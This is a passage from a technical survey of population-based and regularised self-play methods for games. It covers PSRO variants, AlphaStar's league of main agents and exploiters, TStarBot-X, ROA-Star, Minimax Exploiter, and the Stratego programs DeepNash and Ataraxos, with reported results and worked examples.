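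Rectified Nash can fail to reach an equilibrium. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Pipeline PSRO* by adding a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the others by 2/5 of a point. Starting from rock, the method adds paper and then scissors. Rock now trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors. The best response is rock itself, which earns 1/2, while the fourth move earns 2/5. The same happens for paper and scissors, so the method stops without finding the fourth move. Ordinary PSRO would find it in the next round, because against an even mixture of all three moves the fourth earns 2/5 and the others earn zero.

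Rectified Nash also fails in other games. McAleer and colleagues found that it rarely converged in random games. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) found in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* that it stalled in Kuhn poker, a very small card game, and kept cycling through the same policies. They point out that the method was designed for symmetric games, which Kuhn poker is not, but that doesn't explain the failure in the four-move example, which is symmetric.

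Rectified Nash is meant to find a game's full range of strategies as well as its equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves describe one way this can fail. If every agent has its own specific weakness, the method can keep finding exploits that each work against only one agent. The population then grows into a large collection of narrow specialists.

### Training several generations at once

PSRO is slow because each agent has to finish training before the next can start. Pipeline PSRO trains several agents at once. Suppose ten agents are frozen and three computers are available. The first computer trains agent 11 against the equilibrium mixture of the frozen ten. The second trains agent 12 against a mixture that also includes the unfinished agent 11, and the third trains agent 13 against a mixture of all twelve others. Once agent 11 stops improving, it joins the frozen agents and the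 first computer starts on agent 14.

Agents 12 and 13 start learning basic skills early, even though their opponents are still changing. Each agent finishes its training against only frozen opponents, which preserves PSRO's guarantee. DCH also trains its levels in parallel, but it requires the number of levels to be set in advance and never freezes the lower ones. McAleer and colleagues found that small changes in the lowest levels could destabilize every level above them.

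In Leduc poker, with three parallel learners, Pipeline PSRO reached a given level of exploitability almost twice as fast as a simpler method in which all the learners trained against the same mixture. It was also tested on a larger game, Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and roughly 10⁵⁰ possible lines of play. After 820,000 training games, Pipeline PSRO won 65% to 81% of its games against the four existing programs. That was the best result at the time, but earlier Barrage programs were too weak to beat even intermediate human players. Later work on Stratego showed that regularised self-play can do without a population.

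### Best responses written as code

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual oracle with a language model that writes each new agent as a Python program. The model's prompt contains the rules of the game and either the source code of the opponents in the current mixture or a description of their strategies. The rest of the loop is the same as in PSRO.

Hennes and colleagues tried three versions of the oracle, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first, they used the model's first attempt. In the second, the model revised its program up to ten times if the program was losing to the mixture. The third used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a language model proposes changes to many programs and the higher-scoring ones are more likely to be developed further. Each run lasted 20 rounds.

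The first game was 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against each of 43 programs, most of them from past competitions. The second was 100 hands of Leduc poker against three opponents, one that always calls, one that folds whenever it can and one that plays a near-perfect equilibrium strategy. That strategy came from CFR+, an algorithm that repeatedly works through the whole game. The table shows average winnings per match and the loss to the most difficult opponent:

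| | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Rock-paper-scissors: worst loss | Poker: average | Poker: worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, first attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Code, revised | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Code, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Language model choosing every throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | – | – |
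| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | – | – |
| CFR+ | – | – | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The programs easily beat PSRO with neural networks, but not every baseline. In rock-paper-scissors, contextual regret minimisation, an older self-play method, beat all three versions on both measures. The language model that chose every throw had a higher average, but it had to be called 1,000 times per match, whereas a finished program needs no calls.

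In poker, AlphaEvolve's programs won more on average than the equilibrium strategy. This advantage came from the opponent that always calls, against which they won 110.3, compared with 62.1 for the equilibrium strategy. Against the opponent that folds, they won less, 42.0 compared with 57.4. With only three opponents, the average depends heavily on which ones the experimenters chose.

Hennes and colleagues call the worst loss "exploitability", but they measure it only against these fixed opponents. A program written specifically to beat the new agents could win much more.

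Information about opponents made a large difference. When the model wrote rock-paper-scissors programs without being told anything about them, average winnings were still high, at 135.3, but the worst loss rose to 614.2. Without the loop, a language model can evidently write a program that beats many ordinary players, but that program may be extremely fragile. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model had probably seen strategies for such a well-known game in its training data.

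The programs are also readable. The best one for rock-paper-scissors combined 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next throw and gave far more weight to those that had recently worked. The best poker program estimated how often its opponent would fold, and bluffed constantly against opponents that nearly always folded. An engineer can inspect rules like these for weaknesses, which is much harder with a neural network.

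### When the oracle misses the best response

None of these methods is more reliable than its oracle. In the earlier game where C beats B by 10, if training never discovers C, the run ends with A and B in the population and all the weight on B. No known strategy beats B, so its exploitability appears to be 0 when it is actually 10. Anytime PSRO would have the same problem, because it can't protect against C until it finds C.

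For convergence in finite games, Bighashdel and colleagues require that the oracle have some chance of finding a better response whenever one exists. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a good response, especially in complex tasks. An approximate oracle therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability. It can prove that a mixture has a weakness by finding one, but its failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

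The oracle doesn't always need to find the best response. McAleer, Fox and colleagues proved that if a population in a symmetric game lacks some of an equilibrium's strategies, at least one of the missing strategies ties with or beats the current mixture. An oracle that only finds responses that don't lose to the mixture could therefore still add a useful strategy. But other strategies may also tie with or beat the mixture, and the proof provides no way to tell which ones belong to the equilibrium.

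This makes progress hard to judge in large games. In Barrage Stratego, McAleer and colleagues estimated exploitability from how well each new agent did against the existing mixture. The new agents' advantage shrank over time, as it would if the population were becoming robust, but also if the remaining weaknesses were becoming too difficult for the training method to find.

The poker results in Code-Space Response Oracles show how much the oracle can matter. With the same game and outer loop, the worst loss fell from 19.6 with first attempts to 9.8 with revisions and 4.4 with AlphaEvolve. More rounds with a weak oracle may not make up the difference, because each round can miss the same kinds of response. DeepMind addressed this problem in AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, with a league in which some agents trained specifically to find the others' weaknesses.

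## Main agents and exploiters in AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units and strategies. Players see only the areas near their own units and buildings, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is planning. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) described AlphaStar, the first program to reach Grandmaster, the top division of human players, in the full game.

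### Why naive self-play fails in StarCraft II

When DeepMind (2019) presented an early version of AlphaStar, it compared StarCraft to rock-paper-scissors, because no single strategy is best. Among Protoss units, for example, void rays beat immortals, which can't shoot at flying units. Immortals beat stalkers, and stalkers beat void rays. An agent that trains only against the latest version of itself can cycle through armies like these indefinitely.

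New strategies are also very hard to find. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will handle them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back towards ground units. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article published alongside the paper, strategies that are easy to improve crowd out the others, which then look even weaker because the agent has stopped practising them.

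DeepMind used human games to keep a wider range of strategies in use. Every agent first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Later training penalized agents when their choices drifted from those of the network trained to imitate humans. The main agents also received extra rewards in some games for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player built the first 20 buildings and units.

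DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play could not produce strong agents, so it added agents called exploiters to the league. An exploiter tries to expose another agent's mistakes rather than beat every opponent, much as a friend might when helping someone practise StarCraft.

### Who plays whom

The league had 12 learning agents. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a possible opponent. Over 44 days of training, the league accumulated almost 900 of these copies.

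Main agents have to cope with every opponent, and they are the agents that DeepMind tested against humans. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Vinyals and colleagues give the following rules:

| | Opponents | Adds a frozen copy | Resets to the human-imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main agent** | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main agents it can no longer beat or past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
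| **Main exploiter** | Current main agents, or past copies of them while it is still weak | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time it adds a copy |
| **League exploiter** | All past players | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With 25% probability each time it adds a copy |

At AlphaStar's training speed of about 50,000 steps per second, 2 billion steps took about 11 hours.

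Suppose a main exploiter discovers an early attack that beats all three main agents in 75% of games. A frozen copy of the exploiter then joins the league, and the main agents keep playing against it until they learn to defend against the attack. The copy is useful for this even though it may be easy to beat for an opponent that expects the attack. Meanwhile, the exploiter starts again from the network trained to imitate humans, which makes it more likely to find a different attack.

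The league kept training its main agents throughout, whereas PSRO usually trains a new agent in each round. Each type of agent in the league also had its own mixture of opponents.

### Prioritised opponents

Instead of choosing evenly among past players, AlphaStar used prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which takes the agent's results against them into account. If *x*_B is the agent's current probability of beating player B, the probability of choosing B as the next opponent is

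*P*(B) = *f*(*x*_B) / Σ_C *f*(*x*_C)

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents. Vinyals and colleagues used two versions of the weighting function *f*:

- **Hard weighting:** *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p*, which favours the opponents that beat the agent most often. A higher *p* concentrates the games on fewer opponents.
- **Variance weighting:** *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents close to the agent's own level.

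Take an agent that beats three past players with probabilities 0.95, 0.6 and 0.2. With *p* = 2, the hard weights are 0.05² = 0.0025, 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.8² = 0.64. They sum to 0.8025, so the third player gets 0.64/0.8025, or about 80% of the games. The variance weights are 0.0475, 0.24 and 0.16. The shares are:

| Probability of beating the opponent | Even choice | Hard weighting, *p* = 1 | Hard weighting, *p* = 2 | Variance weighting |
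|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 33% | 4% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 0.60 | 33% | 32% | 20% | 54% |
| 0.20 | 33% | 64% | 80% | 36% |

An open reimplementation of the league, DI-engine's *starcraft player*, uses the squared version when it checks for strong past exploiters.

The hard weighting matters most when a serious weakness is rare. Suppose the league contains 100 past players, and the agent beats 99 of them 90% of the time but beats the last one only 10% of the time. If opponents were chosen evenly, the last player would get 1% of the games, and learning to beat it 90% of the time would raise the agent's average win rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so training could easily neglect it. With the squared weighting, that player gets 45% of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as moving from maximising the average result towards maximising the worst one.

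But concentrating on the hardest opponents risks disengagement. Main exploiters therefore use the variance weighting when they train against past copies of the main agents, and struggling main agents use it too.

### Testing the parts of the league

Vinyals and colleagues tested their design in a simplified setting, with one map and only Protoss-against-Protoss games. They limited these runs to 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of what each main agent received in the full run. In the Elo ratings below, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0 and the game's built-in "elite" bot has 603.

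| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Some of the increase in relative population performance is unsurprising, because exploiters add new strategies to the league's best mixture even if the main agent learns nothing from them. The Elo ratings are better evidence that the main agent itself improved.

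However, the opponents used to calculate those ratings were not neutral. They were 17 agents trained on particular strategies, and the first 20 main-agent copies and first 20 league exploiters for Protoss from the full AlphaStar run. A main agent that had trained against league exploiters may have had an advantage against opponents produced in the same way.

Another experiment compared ways of choosing opponents for a league with only main agents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training:

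| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, chosen evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, chosen by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Naive self-play learned quickly but forgot more. At a typical point in training, some past version could beat the current agent in more than half of their games. Elo ratings barely reflected this, since naive self-play and the half-and-half mixture differed by only 21 points.

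Human data made a much larger difference than the exploiters did. Without any human data, reinforcement learning reached an Elo of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" bot. Imitating humans without further training reached 936, and starting reinforcement learning from the imitating network reached 1,020. Adding the penalty for drifting from human play raised this to 1,400, and adding the human strategies raised it to 1,540. Competition therefore improved and combined strategies that the agents had largely learned from people, but at least in these short runs, it could not produce competent play by itself.

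### Cycles in the full league

Vinyals and colleagues searched the full run for cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3,000,000 that included an exploiter and only about 200 made up entirely of main-agent copies.

Exploiters outnumbered main-agent copies, but this explains little of the difference. The training speed implies that each main agent contributed roughly 90 of the almost 900 players. If so, about 1 in 40 possible trios with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with about 1 in 16,000 without one.

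Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and the league's Nash equilibrium gave little weight to old players. This is good evidence that the main agents avoided cycling and forgetting within the league. Main exploiters also became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters' success would also have declined if they were no longer strong enough to find the remaining weaknesses.

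### Anonymous games against humans

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. To make the contest fairer, AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map as humans do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The final agents won 61 of 90 games. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players. Agents trained only to imitate humans had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of players.

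AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts and received no information about its opponents' identities. Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to estimate its general strength, and they state that the games did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. An opponent who doesn't know they are facing AlphaStar can't prepare a trick for it or keep using one that works. OpenAI had already come closer to a test of repeated play by letting the public play against its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five.

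There were signs that AlphaStar might have done worse under such conditions. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had played an early version, told DeepMind that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites games in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with a cannon rush, an early attack using gun turrets built near the opponent's base, and attributes the losses to poor scouting. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar weakness in AlphaStar's Zerg play. When a human hid a worker in an unseen part of the map, AlphaStar tended to ignore it and then lost to a surprise attack.

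The cannon rush is especially informative because DeepMind had included it among the 17 strategies it used to check the league's robustness. Defending against one agent's version of a strategy evidently didn't guarantee a defence against a human's. The handful of losses shows that some simple weaknesses remained after league training, though it can't show how often a prepared opponent would have won.

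### TStarBot-X and the cost of useful exploiters

Nine of AlphaStar's 12 learning agents were exploiters, and each used as much hardware as a main agent, so three quarters of the computing power went to agents that DeepMind never intended to use as its final players. *TStarBot-X* examined league training with less computing power. Han and colleagues at Tencent trained a Zerg agent on one map with 288 graphics processors. By their estimate, AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times faster, although it had to cover three races and four maps.

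An initial, smaller-scale copy of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, did not work well. Giving each exploiter as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per attempt. With fewer steps, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent after each reset, and they fell further behind as the main agent improved. After five days, nearly all the agents in the league relied on the same five types of unit.

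Han and colleagues therefore replaced most of the exploiters with new types that didn't have to relearn so much:

- **Specific exploiters** start from one of six networks that had each imitated human games featuring a particular unit or tactic.
- **Evolutionary exploiters** continue training whichever earlier exploiter of this type does best against the main agent.
- **Adaptive evolutionary exploiters** continue from an earlier exploiter that wins 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent, so that it is slightly weaker but still a useful opponent.

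Agents in the new league used a much wider range of units. After 25 and 33 days of training, its main agent won nine of ten games against two players from Master, the division below Grandmaster. The comparison with the copied league is less informative about robustness because it measured which units the agents built, not how easily an opponent could beat them. Han and colleagues also changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much each type of exploiter helped.

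Han and colleagues dropped league exploiters altogether. Since these train against much the same opponents as the main agent, they suspected that extra games between the main agent and its past versions would do just as well, but they did not test this directly. DeepMind's results suggest that league exploiters were useful, but DeepMind did not report a comparison in which the main agent got extra self-play games instead, so the question remains open.

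Strong exploiters also disrupted the main agent's training when the league added several evolutionary exploiters with similar strategies in quick succession. During one period, a strong exploiter was walling off its base and then quickly attacking from the air. In response, the main agent learned to build anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent built a wall, even if it hadn't seen any aircraft. This would waste resources against anyone who built a wall for another reason.

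### ROA-Star and exploiters with assigned strategies

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss and found a similar problem, with the exploiters gradually losing their ability to beat the main agent. This supports the less reassuring explanation for the declining exploiters in DeepMind's run, although the rebuilt league was smaller and ran for only ten days.

Their own system, ROA-Star, narrows each exploiter's search by assigning it a strategy. Huang and colleagues extracted 193 strategies from human games and tracked how well the main agent performed with each one. At each reset, an exploiter became one of three types:

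- **Exploitative (30% of resets):** It starts as a copy of the main agent and practises one of the strategies with which the main agent wins most often. This can reveal weaknesses in the detailed control of units.
- **Explorative (50%):** It starts from the human-imitating network and practises one of the strategies that the main agent follows least accurately. This can reveal weaknesses in overall strategy.
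- **Unconditioned (20%):** It chooses its own strategy, as in AlphaStar.

Explorative exploiters needed a different reward to learn these unfamiliar strategies. AlphaStar's reward measured the overall similarity between the planned and actual build orders, so an agent could score well by building the common units and skipping the difficult ones that made the strategy work. ROA-Star rewards correct steps only up to the first mistake and also trains the agent directly towards the step it missed. On six rarely used strategies, exploiters trained this way completed the full build order 50% to 80% of the time, while those trained with AlphaStar's reward never completed it.

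After ten days of training with equal resources, Huang and colleagues tested both main agents against every player from the two leagues. The rebuilt AlphaStar's lowest win rate against any single opponent was 1%, compared with 44% for ROA-Star. Their average win rates were much closer, at 70.2% and 84.1%.

The exploiters produced only part of this improvement. ROA-Star also trains its agents to predict the opponent's hidden strategy and rewards them for useful scouting. In a five-day comparison of main agents, the rebuilt AlphaStar's worst win rate was 6%. Adding either the new exploiters or the new scouting system alone raised it to about 20%, and adding both raised it to 50%. With randomly assigned exploiter strategies and no scouting system, it was 12%. The ten-day test may also have favoured ROA-Star, because some of the toughest opponents probably came from its own league, where it had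 already trained against them.

Huang and colleagues then ran a version of the test AlphaStar had lacked. Three professional players each played 20 games against ROA-Star's final agent, which had trained for 50 days. Huang and colleagues let them watch replays between games and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. It finished with 10, 12 and 10 wins against the three players.

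Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that could beat the agent continuously. The 60 games support this, but the falling win rates make it hard to predict how another 60 would have gone. The early lead also suggests that a short match against an unprepared human overstates how well an agent will perform over time.

Each ROA-Star agent processed about a quarter as many steps as an AlphaStar agent, and the league had four learning agents instead of 12. The task was also easier, with one race and one map. Even so, the results suggest that directing the exploiters' search can partly make up for having less computing power.

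### The Minimax Exploiter

An exploiter can also learn faster by using information from inside its target. During training, a main agent learns to estimate how good each position is for itself. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, reward an exploiter for reaching positions that the main agent considers bad. The exploiter's reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

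*R*(*s*, *a*) − *αγ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*R* is the game's ordinary reward, *s*′ is the next state, and max *Q* is the main agent's estimate of how well it will do from *s*′ if it takes its best action *a*′. The discount *γ* is slightly below 1, and *α* sets the estimate's weight. The second term disappears once the game is over.

Bairamian and colleagues tested this with *α* set to 0.01 on *For Honor*, a commercial fighting game in which the agents received 10 points for winning a duel and −10 for losing. If one move leads to a position that the main agent values at −4 and another leads to a position it values at +6, the first earns the exploiter about 0.1 points more. That is small compared with the reward for winning, but the exploiter gets it immediately rather than at the end of the duel. They also subtracted a constant so that the extra term never became positive, because otherwise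 an exploiter might learn to keep collecting it without finishing the duel.

The experiment used one machine to run the games and a cluster with two graphics processors, a tiny fraction of AlphaStar's hardware. An exploiter's training ended when it won 85% of its duels against a frozen main agent. In 100 hours, the league produced 16 successful Minimax Exploiters, compared with 13 ordinary ones. In a separate comparison of the best main agents from four leagues, the one trained with Minimax Exploiters won 80% of 1,000 duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters. It won 66% against the main agent whose exploiters had received extra rewards for landing hits, and 70% against the one whose exploiters had received them for avoiding hits.

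These results show that faster exploiters can produce a stronger main agent for the same training time. Bairamian and colleagues tested the main agents only against one another, so the results don't show how exploitable that agent was. They also used the best run of each method, which makes it harder to know what a typical run would achieve.

The method also has a potential drawback, because the extra reward steers the exploiter away from losing positions that the main agent wrongly rates as good. The most serious weaknesses may lie in those positions. The exploiter can still find them through the reward for winning, but only if *α* is low enough. In Connect 4, Bairamian and colleagues tested an agent that relied entirely on an imperfect opponent's estimates, and it failed to learn to play.

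### Leagues in other games

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that AlphaStar's three types of agent greatly increase the resources needed for training, and many later projects use only parts of the league. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a small league for the bluffing game Coup. The league adds a copy of the main learner every 50,000 games and then trains a new main exploiter from scratch, but has no league exploiters. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces exploiters with a fixed set of 20 varied opponents. Its agent races one of these in a quarter of its training sessions and a past version of itself in the rest. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) keeps PFSP and chooses opponents from the learner's past versions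 and one strong existing agent.

Fixed opponents take less compute because they don't keep learning, but they can't search for weaknesses that appear later in training. Even a league with exploiters can leave many of these weaknesses in place. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in the fighting game Street Fighter by freezing trained agents and training a new exploiter against each one. League training and PSRO made the agents somewhat more robust than ordinary training against a single opponent, but the new exploiter still won about 94% of its games against the league-trained agent.

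## Regularised self-play in Stratego

Leagues and PSRO deal with cycling by training new agents against stored old ones. Regularised self-play instead changes the learning rule so that a single agent can train against itself without cycling. It aims for last-iterate convergence, meaning that the newest version of the agent approaches an equilibrium. Fictitious play guarantees this only for the average over all versions, which is awkward to store or imitate with neural networks.

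### Why gradient steps spiral outward

A game with one number per player shows the problem. One player chooses *x* and wants to lower the product *xy*, while the other chooses *y* and wants to raise it. The equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither player can change the product alone. Suppose both players repeatedly take a small step in whichever direction helps them against the other's current number, as gradient-based training does. With a step size of 0.1:

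- new *x* = *x* − 0.1*y*
- new *y* = *y* + 0.1*x*

Squaring and adding the two new numbers gives 1.01(*x*² + *y*²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005, and turns the point by about 6 degrees. After 100 steps the players are 1.64 times as far from equilibrium as when they started. Smaller steps slow the spiral but never reverse it, and with infinitely small steps the players would circle at a constant distance. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extends a similar result, that learners keep returning close to where they began, from simple zero-sum games to games with many moves and hidden information.

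Regularisation adds a pull towards a reference point. With the reference at (0, 0) and a pull of strength 0.5, the steps become:

- new *x* = *x* − 0.1(*y* + 0.5*x*) = 0.95*x* − 0.1*y*
- new *y* = *y* + 0.1(*x* − 0.5*y*) = 0.95*y* + 0.1*x*

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 0.95² + 0.1² = 0.9125, so after 100 steps only about 1% of the original distance remains. A weaker pull would also stop the spiral, as long as it is above about 0.05 at this step size. Halving the step size halves that minimum.

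### Why the reference point moves

The pull worked so well because the reference was at the equilibrium, which a learner doesn't normally know. Changing the payoff to (*x* − 1)(*y* − 1) moves the equilibrium to (1, 1). If the reference stays at (0, 0), the players settle at (1.2, 0.4), where the pull exactly balances their incentives in the game. A pull of strength 0.1 would leave a much smaller error, but the players would cover only 39% of the distance to the resting point in 100 steps.

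One way out is to weaken the pull gradually during training. Another is to keep its strength and move the reference to wherever the players have settled:

| Reference point | Where the players settle | Distance from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.63 |
| (1.2, 0.4) | (1.28, 0.96) | 0.28 |
| (1.28, 0.96) | (1.07, 1.10) | 0.13 |

Each update of the reference removes 55% of the remaining error. Once the reference reaches the equilibrium, it no longer pulls the players away.

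### DeepNash

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how a moving reference was used to train DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players learn what they are, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 starting hands in Texas Hold'em. A player who always used the same arrangement would be easy to beat, so a good player has to choose among arrangements at random.

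DeepNash's learning rule, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), pulls the agent towards a reference policy by adjusting the reward. If the agent plays an action with probability π and the reference plays it with probability π_ref, the agent's reward falls by η log(π/π_ref) and its opponent's rises by the same amount. With DeepNash's η of 0.2, playing an action twice as often as the reference lowers the agent's reward by about 0.14, compared with a reward of 1 for a win. The agent trains until its policy roughly settles, then that policy becomes the new reference and training repeats.

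Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show a side of a coin and one wins if the sides match. At equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Starting from a reference strategy of 99.9% heads, the players settle on heads 89.6% and 26.3% of the time. Using this result as the new reference gives about 47% and 39%, and repeating the step gives about 48% and 50%.

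After training, DeepNash still had a small probability of making terrible moves, because its network never gave any action a probability of exactly zero. An opponent could make harmless waiting moves until one of these mistakes occurred. Perolat and colleagues therefore added a final stage of training that removed very unlikely actions.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and reached third place in its rankings. Perolat and colleagues describe the agent as an approximate equilibrium but note that finding a best response is computationally intractable in Stratego. Nobody could measure its exploitability directly, so the evidence for its robustness came from win rates.

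Those win rates came from an easy test. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players it faced beat it.

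### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, Ataraxos, which also learns entirely from self-play. Its reference is close to random play and stays fixed, but the pull towards it weakens during training. The updates shrink at the same time, much as in the *xy* game, where a weaker pull is enough when the steps are smaller. The agent's skill remained underdeveloped when the pull weakened too slowly, but weakening it too fast made the agent improve quickly and then lose its variety, which often made it easy to exploit.

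Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also searches before each move. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out candidate moves from 1,000 of these guesses. It then adjusts its move probabilities in one extra learning step, with a pull towards what its main network would have played. In tests among versions of the program, search with this pull raised the Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, while search without it lowered the rating to 1,733. Sokota and colleagues attribute the drop to the search fitting quirks of the program's own network that other opponents don't share.

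| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Its own earlier versions | Nearly random play, with a weakening pull |
| Training games | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Search during play | No | Yes |

The cost of DeepNash is Sokota and colleagues' estimate, based partly on what one of its developers remembered about the training run.

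Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, drew four and lost one. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has replays of the games. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to prepare between games, and earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. This was a much harder test of robustness than DeepNash's games on Gravon. Still, Ataraxos may have weaknesses that even an expert would need more than 20 games to find.

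The same approach worked in Barrage Stratego, the smaller variant on which McAleer and colleagues had tested Pipeline PSRO. Even without search, Ataraxos beat three of the four top-ranked players over 50 games each. Niemeijer came closest, losing 26–21 with three draws. He then lost 31–14 with five draws to the version with search, although he had already learned much about its style.

### Policy gradients against population methods

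Ataraxos is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Researchers had long treated such methods as weak baselines for games with hidden information. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that earlier researchers had tuned them badly. They thought that self-play needs a stronger reward for varied choices than researchers normally use when training a single agent. This reward pulls the agent towards random play.

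Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of noughts and crosses and 3-by-3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has millions of situations that a player can distinguish, far more than Leduc poker. They then compared seven algorithms, testing 50 settings of each on every game with three random seeds, and reran the best five settings with ten new seeds. The comparison took 7,000 training runs and over 345,000 hours of processor time.

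PSRO, R-NaD, and neural versions of fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation did not outperform three ordinary policy-gradient methods. PSRO sometimes found an equilibrium in one version of Hex but did badly in most of the other games. R-NaD and fictitious play came close in a few cases.

These results are strong evidence against dismissing policy gradients but weaker evidence against population methods in general, because Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO and stopped every run after 10 million steps, when all the algorithms were probably still improving. Short runs especially disadvantage PSRO, which has to train a series of agents. The policy-gradient methods also started with a variety bonus that had worked in earlier research, which may have made them easier to tune.

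*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gives the first proof that a policy-gradient method approaches a regularised equilibrium through self-play in imperfect-information games like Stratego. "Best-iterate" means that some version of the policy gets close during training, but it may not be the last one. The regularised equilibrium also contains the bias that regularisation introduces.

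### Choosing what to pull towards

Two methods from 2026 replace R-NaD's occasional snapshots with a continuously updated average of the agent. Savcı (2026) argues in *GARIP* that a snapshot that is too old drags the agent back towards outdated play. A snapshot replaced every 200 updates has an average age of about 100 updates but a maximum age of about 200, whereas a running average can stay about 100 updates behind throughout. In a coin-collecting game, the running average produced no exploitable agents in 40 runs, while the snapshot produced ten. Across all settings tested, however, the difference in failure rates could be due to chance. Savcı proves that GARIP's last iterate converges if it starts near certain equilibria, but convergence from any starting point remains a conjecture.

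Savcı also trained agents on four board games, froze them, and trained a new opponent against each one. The table shows how often that opponent won, so lower numbers are better:

| | Naive self-play | Fixed reference | Snapshot (R-NaD) | Running average (GARIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
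| Hex | 93% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

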